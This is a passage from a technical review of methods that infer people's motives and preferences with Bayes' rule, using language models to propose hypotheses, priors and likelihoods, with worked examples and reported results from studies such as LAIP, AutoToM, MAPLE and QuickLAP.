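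Other mental limitations need their own models. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour as a result of imperfect memory. For example, an agent might search a room twice because it forgot the first search. According to the paper, its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The paper also assumes that the agent and the observer both know how the environment works.

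All these methods require someone to list the goals and describe the setting formally, with a numerical penalty for every action. This is feasible for a maze, but for the work lunch someone would have to quantify the embarrassment of ordering steak while the boss is paying.

### Likelihoods from a language model

For each motive on the list, the observer can describe the menu, the spending limit and a diner with that motive to a language model in ordinary words, and ask how likely the diner is to order each dish. The model's answers serve as P(a | g) in Bayes' rule.

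The prompt has to ask for the probability of the action given the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that lists an agent's actions and asks for a "likelihood score" for each goal, with the scores adding up to 1. Despite their name, these scores are posteriors, because they add up to 1 across the goals, whereas likelihoods add up to 1 across the possible actions for a given goal. Multiplying the scores by a separate prior would count the language model's own prior as evidence from the choice.

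Even with the right question, the answers are useful only if the model predicts people well. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this on 9,831 problems in which people chose between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Nearly everyone wants more money, so the motive is fairly clear and the test mostly concerns how people turn it into a choice.

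Liu and colleagues asked two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to predict which gambles a participant would choose. They compared the predictions with the real choices and with expected value theory, in which the chooser multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds the results and takes the gamble with the higher total. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value theory, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, the correlation was 0.90.

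The models predicted people's choices no better without written reasoning. Their predictions were noisy, and an analysis of GPT-4 Turbo found that in many cases it ignored the probabilities in the gambles. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the measure. Expected value theory always predicts a single choice, while people split between the two gambles, so even people who followed the theory with a low β would have a correlation below 1. Some departures from expected value may also be rational. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk, which is a preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the models may be wrong about people's reward functions as well as their planners.

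The more serious problem for Bayes' rule is that the predictions were all or nothing. In a check on 1,000 problems, the models' reasoned answers did not vary between repetitions, so Liu and colleagues collected only one answer per problem. Used as a likelihood, such an answer gives one gamble a probability of 1 and the other 0, like a Boltzmann rule with an infinite β. If a person chooses the gamble with probability 0, Bayes' rule eliminates a motive that may well be the true one. For three of the four models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the correlation with people's real choices but also increased the average squared error, probably because the predictions became so extreme.

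One remedy is to ask what share of people would choose each option, although in Liu and colleagues' experiment this only slightly reduced the predictions' correlation with expected value. Another is to mix the prediction with an even split. Giving the even split a weight of 20% changes a prediction of 100% and 0% into 90% and 10%, so a single choice can favor one motive over another by at most 9 to 1. This weight has much the same effect as β, and the observer still needs data on real choices to set it.

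### Agreement with human judges

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, using an experiment published by Jern and colleagues in 2017. Participants saw 47 decisions in which another person chose a group of sweets from those on offer, always one containing a particular sweet, X. They ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Choosing X alone over a group containing both A and B suggests a strong liking, while taking X when nothing else is on offer suggests little. In a second version the items were electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two is weak evidence about the chosen shock because most people would want fewer shocks.

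Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with those of an ideal observer, who applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the person follows the Luce rule. For sweets the correlation was 0.98, which suggests that people interpret others' choices much as if the choosers were rational but noisy.

The language models could not reliably rank 47 decisions at once, so Liu and colleagues asked them to compare the decisions in pairs, which took 1,081 comparisons per ranking. The table gives their results with chain-of-thought prompting as rank correlations, where 1 means identical order.

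| Model | Predicted gambles and expected value | Predicted gambles and people's real choices | Inferences about sweets and human observers' inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o's inferences about sweets were nearly the same as those of human observers, although its predictions of people's gambles were much less accurate. For shocks, its correlation with human observers was lower, at 0.87, but still higher than its correlation of 0.74 with the closest ideal observer. When people's inferences differed from the ideal observer's, GPT-4o's tended to differ in the same direction. The original experiment may have been in the models' training data, but Liu and colleagues argue that their rewording and shuffling ruled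 out simple recall.

The 0.97 measures agreement between two observers, not whether either was right about the person who chose the sweets, because the experiment did not compare their inferences with that person's actual likings. If both observers overrate how rational people are, they will make the same mistakes and agree closely. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really were. A language model whose motive attributions seem sensible to human readers may likewise share their errors. Ranking also hides overconfidence, since an observer who is 73% sure of a preference and one who is 95% sure can put the same decisions in the same order.

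Together, the two experiments don't directly prove that the models misjudge motives. People may choose sweets more consistently than they choose gambles, in which case treating them as rational would do less harm. Testing this would require choices from people whose preferences the researchers had measured separately.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues ran the preference experiment in April and May 2024, and the models they tested are now well behind the strongest. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on the models of 2026. Several newer studies examine the choices that models make for themselves. In Liu and colleagues' data, those choices resembled the ones the models predicted people would make.

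Newer models that reason before answering follow expected value even more closely. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. Expected value had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.14 with people's choices. The human figure is low partly because they picked gambles where people tend to depart from the theory. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most older models also calculated the expected value correctly but gave more weight to the story around the gamble, while newer ones chose based on the expected value.

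This does not extend to every kind of choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as a small treat, as when it suggested a routine purchase. People show similar shifts. The models' shifts were not reliably smaller in larger models or when models reasoned in writing.

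A model that chooses well may still predict people badly, so researchers have to check its predictions of people separately. *S1CogBench* (2026) compared the two abilities on tasks from psychology. In a planning task, a Qwen model earned the highest reward of the open models but assigned a typical probability of about 9% to the actions people took, compared with about 20% if it had treated all actions as equally likely. In another task, a different model, Nox, had both the highest reward and the best predictions of people among the open models.

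Strategic games provide a more direct test, because a player has to predict other people to win. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and if everyone continues this reasoning without limit, they all pick 0. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play this game, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty-one of them changed their guess according to the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the models could also have learned from text that computers play such games well.

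A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, and Kim reports that people typically guess between 22 and 33. This suggests that newer models do not treat people as perfectly rational in this game. However, Kim's models did not play against real people, so the result does not show how often they would have won.

Economists at HSE University in Russia had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, replay 16 earlier experiments in which people had played versions of the game, and compared the results with the human ones. According to the university's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models picked higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists, as they should. But they still played as if people were more logical than they were, and often lost because they played "too smart".

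The same error could distort a judgement about motives. Suppose a woman who wants to win picks 33 because she expects the others to guess at random. If an observer's choice model predicts that anyone who wants to win will pick a number near 0, it gives her guess a very low probability under that motive. The observer is then likely to conclude that she did not care about winning.

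## Updating a list of possible goals as actions are observed

An observer can apply Bayes' rule after each action in a sequence, using the posterior from one step as the prior for the next. Inverse planning works this way, inferring a person's goals from how likely each possible goal would make the observed actions. Since 2023, several groups have used language models for parts of this process, sometimes including listing the possible goals.

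### One update after every move

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe a method they call LAIP. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe.) The language model makes the guesses and a program does the arithmetic:

1. The language model reads a description of the setting and lists possible motives, with a prior probability for each.
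2. For each motive, in a separate query, it considers what the person can see and do at that moment, then gives the probability of each available action.
3. The person acts.
4. The program uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probability of each motive.
5. These posteriors become the priors for the next move, and the process returns to step 2.

The action enters the calculation only at step 4, so the method does not count it twice, and the circumstances enter at step 2.

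### The restaurant task

The main test takes place in a simulated food court with three restaurants. A diner called Bob can see only the Chinese restaurant from his starting room. He expects the Japanese and Mexican restaurants to be open but can't be sure until he gets closer. He moves to a second room, where he could go straight into the Chinese restaurant, but he walks on to a third. From there he sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed. The Mexican restaurant is open, but Bob goes back to the second room and eats Chinese food.

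We can infer more about Bob's preferences from his route than from his meal. He walked past the Chinese restaurant, so he probably wanted something else more. He then turned away from the Mexican restaurant, so he probably likes Chinese food better than Mexican. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer gives equal probability to the six possible rankings of the three cuisines. Bob's first move fits every ranking. At each later point he has three options. He chooses the one his ranking predicts 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time. His three informative moves are passing the Chinese restaurant, turning back and going in to eat.

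- If he ranks Japanese first and Chinese second, all three moves are as predicted, so their joint probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.
- If he ranks Chinese first, walking past it was a mistake, which gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 for each of the two such rankings.
- If he ranks Mexican above Chinese, both later moves were mistakes, which gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225 for each of the three such rankings.

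The Japanese–Chinese–Mexican ranking ends up with a probability of 89%. An observer who does the same arithmetic but leaves out the closure expects anyone who wants Japanese food to keep walking, so the joint probability for that ranking falls to 0.00225. This observer mistakes the effect of the closure for a preference for Chinese food, giving the two Chinese-first rankings a combined 90% and the correct ranking 2.5%.

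Gelpí and colleagues ran the task ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 20 hypotheses that GPT-4o had written. In the main test, every hypothesis began with a probability of 5%. LAIP gave the Japanese–Chinese–Mexican ranking a final probability of 48.4%, compared with 11.9% for a chain-of-thought prompt and 1.2% for a plain prompt. ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions, gave it 3.7%, and Reflexion, which has a model comment on its own earlier attempts, gave it 0.3%. With both of these methods, the model became more confident that Bob preferred Chinese food. The plain prompt, ReAct and Reflexion therefore gave the best explanation a lower probability than the 5% it started with.

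GPT-4o had the relevant fact, since its prompts stated whether each visible restaurant was open. To see whether this fact made a difference, Gelpí and colleagues repeated the task with the Japanese restaurant open and Bob making the same moves. His behaviour then suggests weak or inconsistent tastes, because someone keen on Japanese food would have gone in. LAIP's probability for the Japanese–Chinese–Mexican ranking fell from 48.4% to 0.3%, and it gave a total of 41.8% to three hypotheses that fit better, such as that Bob chooses at random or takes the most convenient option. The plain prompt's probability for the ranking hardly changed, rising from 1.2% to 1.9%.

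Newer models may be able to interpret Bob's route without this help. The task is also unusually simple, because a few sentences describe every relevant circumstance and Bob has only a handful of moves.

### What equal priors leave untested

When all hypotheses start with the same probability, the posterior depends only on the likelihoods. The 48.4% result therefore shows that GPT-4o gave sensible probabilities for each move when asked about one hypothesis at a time, and that combining them by calculation worked. The main test had no biased prior, so it does not show that a person's choices can correct one.

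LAIP can use a prior from the language model. Before Bob had moved, the prompt that produced the 20 hypotheses also asked GPT-4o how likely each one was. An appendix charts the results with these priors, but it does not discuss how far the priors were from equal or how much Bob's moves changed them.

A biased prior matters less when the evidence is strong. In the worked example, the three moves favour the Japanese–Chinese–Mexican ranking over either Chinese-first ranking by 18 to 1, so a Chinese-first ranking would stay ahead only if the prior had favoured it by more than 18 to 1. A single ambiguous move would be much weaker evidence, and the prior would have more influence on the result.

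### Who should do the arithmetic

In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested the full method, a version in which the language model computed the posterior itself, and a version that put every step into one prompt. They used ten routes and seven language models, and compared each method with an optimal observer, a program that assumes that Bob thinks each restaurant has a 95% chance of being open and that he makes a random move 1% of the time.

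With GPT-4o, the full method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the optimal observer's. The correlation was 0.97 when GPT-4o did the final calculation itself, so it did not need a program for that step. The single prompt reached 0.80, and the plain prompt 0.22. For GPT-4o, most of the benefit came from dividing the problem into separate questions.

Weaker models needed the program to calculate the posterior. The correlation between GPT-3.5's answers and the optimal observer's was 0.62 with the full method but −0.02 when GPT-3.5 calculated the posterior itself. Every model had a correlation of at least 0.55 with the full method. No model's answers to a plain or chain-of-thought prompt were significantly correlated with the optimal observer's.

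Gelpí and colleagues suggest that LAIP's answers also match human intuitions, because people agreed with a similar optimal observer in an earlier experiment. They did not collect human answers for this task.

### Four lunches with Alice

The third study is closer to how people infer motives in everyday life. Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise birthday party, so she watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Another language model, Gemma 2, plays Alice. On three occasions, something other than Alice's favourite foods determines her choice. For example, on a work trip the only options are fast food, coffee and doughnuts, and on another day she is ill and needs plain food. She eats Thai food once.

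Since Alice could eat almost anything, GPT-4o has to propose the possible actions as well as the motives. It writes 20 hypotheses about her tastes and, for each lunch, six things she might do. Her real choice may not match any of the six, so the program weights the probability of each one by how similar it is to a description of what she chose.

Alice's true preferences were for Thai and Indian food. LAIP gave the hypotheses that she loves Thai food and that she loves Indian food a combined probability of 37.1%, while a plain prompt gave them 4.7%. The plain prompt gave a combined 62.2% to three other hypotheses, that she loves comfort food, prefers simple home cooking or is careful with money. It rated being careful with money most likely, at 25.1%, while LAIP gave that hypothesis 1.2%. The plain prompt made the same error as an observer who calls the man at the work lunch thrifty without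 considering what else he could have ordered.

The result for Indian food is less impressive than it looks. Alice never expressed a taste for Indian food, and LAIP still assigned it 18.5%, almost as much as Thai food at 18.9%. But LAIP also assigned 14.5% to Mexican food, which Gelpí and colleagues do not count as correct. LAIP was right to treat most of the lunches as weak evidence, but such evidence can't distinguish between cuisines that Alice never had a good opportunity to choose. The study also covers only one invented colleague.

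### Two earlier systems

Earlier systems used the language model for fewer tasks. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 only to translate a written description of an obstacle course into code, which a planning program then used to infer the goal. The description named the possible goals, which were gold, silver and bronze trophies. The prior favoured trophies that took fewer steps to reach, and the likelihoods came from the Boltzmann rule. With only three goals, the program could calculate the posterior exactly without discarding any goals.

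In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of a contestant, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Under NIPE's rule, the prior probabilities are 48% for gold, 32% for silver and 19% for bronze. The contestant then walks 4 steps south, away from the gold and past the silver. NIPE and human judges concluded that she wanted the bronze, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the silver when asked directly.

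Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's judgements had almost no correlation with people's under an unusual rule that keys open only doors of a different colour. These figures measure only how closely each model agrees with people, because the contestant is fictional and has no real goal to check against.

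In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an inverse planner and a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated apartment. Each question offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%. In one example, Mary opens a kitchen cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she wants the chips or a condiment bottle. She could have taken the chips but didn't, so she more likely wants the bottle.

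GPT-4 answered only 2.7% of such questions correctly from a written description. This is far worse than guessing, so it was making the same mistake nearly every time. Jin and colleagues suspect that it took the goal to be one of the objects inside the container, whatever the person did next. That cabinet happened to contain chips, and GPT-4 treated their presence as a sign that Mary wanted them.

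Jin and colleagues' planner, BIP-ALM, takes its two hypotheses from the answer choices and gives them equal priors. For the likelihoods, it uses the probability of each observed action under a small language model fine-tuned on simulated household activity. Gelpí and colleagues later tested LAIP on the same goal questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and models answered correctly when they had only the written descriptions.

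| What the person does or believes | People | GPT-4 | BIP-ALM with GPT-J | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards a container that holds the object they want | 85.8 | 48.0 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Walks towards a container while wrongly believing that a certain object is not in it | 76.7 | 42.7 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Opens a container, looks inside and closes it | 65.0 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 80.4 |
| Heads in the direction of a distant object | 68.3 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 64.3 |
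| All goal questions | 74.0 | 34.0 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

LAIP raised accuracy on questions like the one about Mary from 2.7% to 80.4%. Both scores used GPT-4, so the improvement came from how the method used the model. But an explicit update does not guarantee a good answer, since BIP-ALM scored 30.7% on these questions, which is worse than guessing. Bayes' rule can't correct a choice model that fails to make it unlikely that someone who wants chips will leave them in the cabinet. LAIP was also slightly worse than guessing when the person had a false belief. In those questions, the likelihood has to depend on what the person thinks is in the container rather than what is there.

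### Stopping when the answer is confident

LAIP uses every move, and its researchers decide beforehand what kind of motive to look for. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of these decisions. Given a question about someone's mind, it starts with the most recent action and the few mental states that seem necessary to answer. A language model proposes hypotheses for each state and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program drops hypotheses that these estimates make unlikely and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

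It then decides whether to look further, using a score for each version of the analysis:

U = −H − α · |M|

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental states in the analysis, and α is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, the program adds another mental state, such as a belief or a goal. If that doesn't raise the score enough, it includes an earlier action.

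In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet with them. AutoToM has to judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first analysis leaves out her goal and her action, and gives each answer a 50% probability. It then adds her goal and action, because starting a bouquet with those roses is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

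With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On MMToM-QA, the scores were 75.5% and 44.0%. A version for which the researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand averaged 82.7%, so choosing them automatically lowered the average by only 1.8 points. Dropping unlikely hypotheses had little effect on accuracy, but without this step the program used 53% more tokens.

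The program stops once it is confident enough, which could be a problem for motive attribution. Bob's last action was to enter the Chinese restaurant, which a liking for Chinese food explains well. If the program starts with that action, it might become confident and stop before it reaches the moment when he found the Japanese restaurant closed. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a case, but they found that a version limited to the last action scored much lower. A version that always used every action was also less accurate, perhaps because it included irrelevant details.

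### Hypotheses that change along the way

*AutoToM* and LAIP both score hypotheses that stay the same while the program evaluates them. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, let the language model rewrite them as the story unfolds. Their method, called thought-tracing, works as follows:

1. The language model infers what the person noticed at each point in the story.
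2. It writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, which start with equal weights.
3. After each event, it rewrites each hypothesis to fit the story so far.
4. When the person acts, it rates how likely the action is under each hypothesis by choosing from six phrases, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings set the new weights.
5. If one or two hypotheses have most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the current set in proportion to their weights, so weak hypotheses tend to disappear and strong ones appear more than once. If the hypotheses become too similar, the language model paraphrases them.

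Thought-tracing loosely resembles sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique for tracking something hidden with a small set of weighted guesses. The language model writes each hypothesis after it is shown the action, then weights the hypothesis by how well it explains that same action. Full sequential Monte Carlo corrects for how the guesses were made, but Kim and colleagues leave this correction out because it needs probabilities that most model providers do not reveal. Their method can therefore count an action twice, which favours the explanations the model is most likely to generate from that action.

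Thought-tracing usually improved overall scores on four benchmarks, but it lowered scores on the MMToM-QA goal questions. GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, Llama 3.3 70B from 42.9% to 27.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 28.6% to 21.4% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 32.7% to 29.6%. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to thought-tracing raised all four scores, but GPT-4o and Llama still did worse than with chain of thought alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored between 57% and 60% without thought-tracing.

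Kim and colleagues found a pattern in the errors of all the models. When someone searching an apartment kept passing the same object without picking it up, the models often proposed it as the goal. GPT-4 made a similar mistake about Mary and the chips. Reweighting cannot fix this if all four hypotheses name the wrong object.

The researchers also tested how much each part of the method contributed. Giving all hypotheses equal weight throughout lowered scores by 0 to 9 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Leaving out the step that infers what the person noticed lowered them by 9 to 21 points on two benchmarks about beliefs, but only 0 to 7 points on MMToM-QA. On the belief benchmarks, inferring what the person noticed helped more than updating the weights.

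### A robot that infers its partner's goal

Most of these tests use invented people. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with real people. A person and a robot built a structure together from coloured pieces. Each could see a picture of how it should look from their own side, but not the other's picture, so the robot had to infer the person's target.

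The robot considered four possible pictures, which the researchers had chosen, and gave each a prior of 25%. For each picture, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and then rated how well the prediction matched what the person did. These ratings served as likelihoods. The robot never dropped a picture from the list.

Five graduate students needed an average of 5.2 steps when the robot inferred their target and 6.4 steps when it used the same planner without this inference. The average probability the robot gave the correct picture rose after each update. This is encouraging because the researchers knew the true target and could check the inference against it, rather than only against another observer's opinion. But the sample is tiny, and the robot updated its probabilities only twice per task. The participants could also talk to the robot, which used what they said as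 evidence, so the rise may not come from their actions alone.

Assigned targets are also easier to infer than ordinary motives, because the correct picture was always on the list and the participants had no reason to hide or change their goal.

### Who supplies each part

The table compares the sources of the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods in the six systems.

| System | Hypotheses | Prior | Likelihood | How it drops hypotheses |
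|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE, by Ying and colleagues | The written scenario | Higher for goals that take fewer steps | Planning program with the Boltzmann rule | It keeps all of them |
| BIP-ALM, by Jin and colleagues | The two answers on offer | Equal | Small fine-tuned language model | It keeps both |
| LAIP, by Gelpí and colleagues | Language model | Equal in the main test | Language model, one hypothesis at a time | It keeps all of them |
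| AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Language model | It removes those with low estimated probabilities |
| Thought-tracing, by Kim and colleagues | Language model, with rewriting | Equal | Language model, from six verbal ratings | It redraws the set according to the weights |
| Robot partner, by Mangalindan and colleagues | Researchers | Equal | Language model, by comparing predicted and real actions | It keeps all four |

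Equal priors are common, but they favor any motive that appears on the list more than once. The 20 hypotheses about Alice include both "loves comfort food" and "prefers simple, home-cooked meals", which are nearly the same. With equal priors, this taste would start with twice the probability of a love of Thai food because the language model described it twice.

All 20 hypotheses also concern Alice's tastes, habits or background, and none is that she eats whatever is nearby. LAIP could still take the small town and the illness into account through the likelihoods, but every answer it could give was about what kind of person she is. Some hypotheses went well beyond the information in the prompt. One was that her family comes from Greece, although the prompt described the food court at her workplace and contained nothing about her family.

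Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the method could then reinforce. They add that people should be careful about calling the resulting inferences more "rational", especially when they could harm disadvantaged groups. Suppose two employees with different names each miss a deadline, and the model lists "careless" as a possible trait for only one of them. Only that employee can end up with the label, even if the program gives equal priors to everything on each list and makes no arithmetic errors.

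## Learning one person's preferences from repeated choices

The systems in the previous section chose among motives written in words, such as a love of Thai food, and the right motive could be missing from the list. Another approach describes a person by numerical weights, one for each feature of the options, showing how much they care about it. A diner might have a weight of −0.8 for price, 0.5 for taste and 0 for speed. A dish's value to that diner is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, so the weights define a simple reward function.

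Every combination of weights is a candidate, so nobody has to list the motives, but someone still has to list the features. If no feature records that the employer pays only up to a fixed sum, the estimated weight for price will include the effect of that limit, and the man at the work lunch will again look thrifty.

Researchers have tried two ways of learning the weights. In explicit updating, a program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and revises it with Bayes' rule, while a language model translates what the person says into numbers. In implicit updating, the language model is given the person's past choices in its prompt and predicts the next one.

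### Turning an instruction into a prior

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, describe an explicit system for tasks such as route planning. It scores each route on ten features, including time, safety and scenery, and has to find out how much a driver cares about each one:

1. The driver writes an instruction, for example that they want a safe, scenic drive and are in no hurry.
2. The language model reads the instruction and the list of features and proposes a set of weights. Repeated queries at a non-zero temperature give a collection of such sets.
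3. The program shows the driver two routes and asks which is better. It favours pairs on which its current candidate weights disagree most.
4. The driver picks one and can add an explanation, or reply that the comparison is too hard.
5. The program updates the distribution over weights and returns to step 3.

The prior probability of any set of weights w depends on how far it lies from the language model's proposals:

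P(w) ∝ exp(−b · average distance from w to the proposals)

The designers choose the constant b, and a larger b makes the prior harder to move. The likelihood of each answer comes from the Boltzmann rule applied to two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Mahmud and colleagues also tried having the language model set a minimum and maximum for each weight, so that no answer could move the weight outside that range. This version performed worse in both of their tests.

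The tests used simulated people with known weights. One test was the route task. In the other, a household robot had to learn preferences such as whether its owner minded it putting plates on the floor. The table shows results after five answers, with conversational instructions. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the system predicted correctly. Extra cost is how much worse the system's plans scored under the person's true weights than plans made with those weights. B-REX is an earlier method that learns from the answers alone.

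| Source of the prior | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Household: accuracy | Household: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B-REX) | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |

A prior from a language model usually helped, but in the household task GPT-4o mini's prior nearly tripled the extra cost compared with using no language model. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to instructions for which the model inferred badly wrong weights. Five answers did not correct the error. The system still predicted choices with 83% accuracy, slightly better than B-REX's 82%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

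Mahmud and colleagues extended the test with Mistral 7B to 30 questions. On the route task, the direction of the learned weights (their proportions to one another) hardly changed after the initial instruction. They conclude that language sets the direction and that answers mainly set the overall size of the weights. Larger weights act like a higher β, so the answers mostly taught the system how consistently the person chose. This is harmless when the instruction has set the direction correctly. They did not test a deliberately misleading instruction, so their results do not show whether 30 answers could have corrected a wrong direction.

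A question provides evidence only if the person can answer it, and the most informative questions are often the hardest to answer. In the route task, the simulated driver could answer about 64% of all possible questions but only 43% of those that the program picked for being informative. When Gemini 1.5 Pro used the driver's earlier complaints to filter out questions it judged too hard, the share rose to 58%. In the household task, the same filter produced only one to three extra answers over 30 questions.

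### Combining a remark with a physical correction

People often comment on a choice as they make it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that is heading too close to some traffic cones. The driver turns the wheel and says, "Stay away from the cones!" The turn moves the car away from the cones, but also out of the middle of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. The turn alone doesn't show which of these changes the driver wanted.

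The choice model for the turn is a version of the Boltzmann rule:

P(corrected path | planned path, w) ≈ exp(Σ wᵢ · ΔΦᵢ − λ · D²)

ΔΦᵢ is how much the correction changes feature i, such as the distance from the cones. D is the distance between the two paths, and λ reflects the effort of making a large correction. Effort is a situational reason for a small turn, but the effort term does not contain the weights, so in this approximation it does not affect what the car learns about them.

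A language model interprets the remark in two queries. In the first, it marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the remark, which produces a mask of ones and zeros. In the second, it proposes a shift μ in each weight and gives its confidence m, from 0 to 1. The program then treats these outputs as follows:

- The mask sets the prior for each weight, a bell curve centred on the current estimate. The curve is wide for relevant features and very narrow for irrelevant ones. Its precision, Λ, is one divided by its variance.
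- The proposed shift counts as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants. Its variance σ² is close to zero when the model is confident and large when it is not.

Multiplying the prior and the two likelihoods gives another bell curve, whose peak is the new estimate. For each feature:

new w = old w + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Λ is 1 for relevant features and 1,000 for the rest, and that the turn increases the car's distance from both the cones and the lane's centre by 0.5. If the driver says nothing, the update adds ΔΦ to every weight, so both weights rise by 0.5 and the car infers that the driver likes to leave the lane. If the driver mentions the cones, the model might output a shift of 2 for them with high confidence (σ² = 0.1). The cone weight then rises by 1.86 and the lane weight hardly changes. If the driver says only "Stay away!", the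 model might output a shift of 1 with low confidence (σ² = 9). The cone weight then rises by 0.55, close to the 0.5 from the turn alone.

The method assumes that the model's proposed shifts are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful, which Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem. The prompt for interpreting the remark also includes the effect of the physical correction, and the formula adds that correction separately, so the same correction can count twice. Leaving that effect out of the prompt made the results worse, because the model then had little information for interpreting vague remarks.

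### Tests with vague and contradictory remarks

The simulated tests used remarks ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". Error was the squared difference between the learned and true weights after both were rescaled to the same length. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the average error after four corrections was 0.076 for QuickLAP, 0.303 for a version that used only the mask, and 0.594 for corrections alone. The reported spread across remarks, 0.109, was larger than QuickLAP's average error, so some phrasings presumably worked much worse than others. Averaged over four driving scenes, QuickLAP's error after one correction was lower than either alternative's after four.

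In simulation, dropping the physical correction from the formula made little difference. In the most complex driving scene, the error was 0.202 without the correction and 0.206 with it. But the simulated remarks referred directly to the system's features, while the fifteen untrained people who used a steering wheel often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no single feature. With these participants, the full method had an error of 0.46, significantly lower than the 0.57 from language alone and the 0.58 from corrections alone. They also preferred the full method to both, although they did not find it significantly easier to use than corrections alone.

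One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake, and the combined update still recovered the driver's intention. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model inferred the intended word from the scene. These are single incidents, and Abi Nader and colleagues did not systematically measure how the method handles contradictory input. They also did not report any case where the driver steered correctly but the language model misread the words. Under the formula, a confident misreading would outweigh the correct steering.

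### Learning from choices in the prompt

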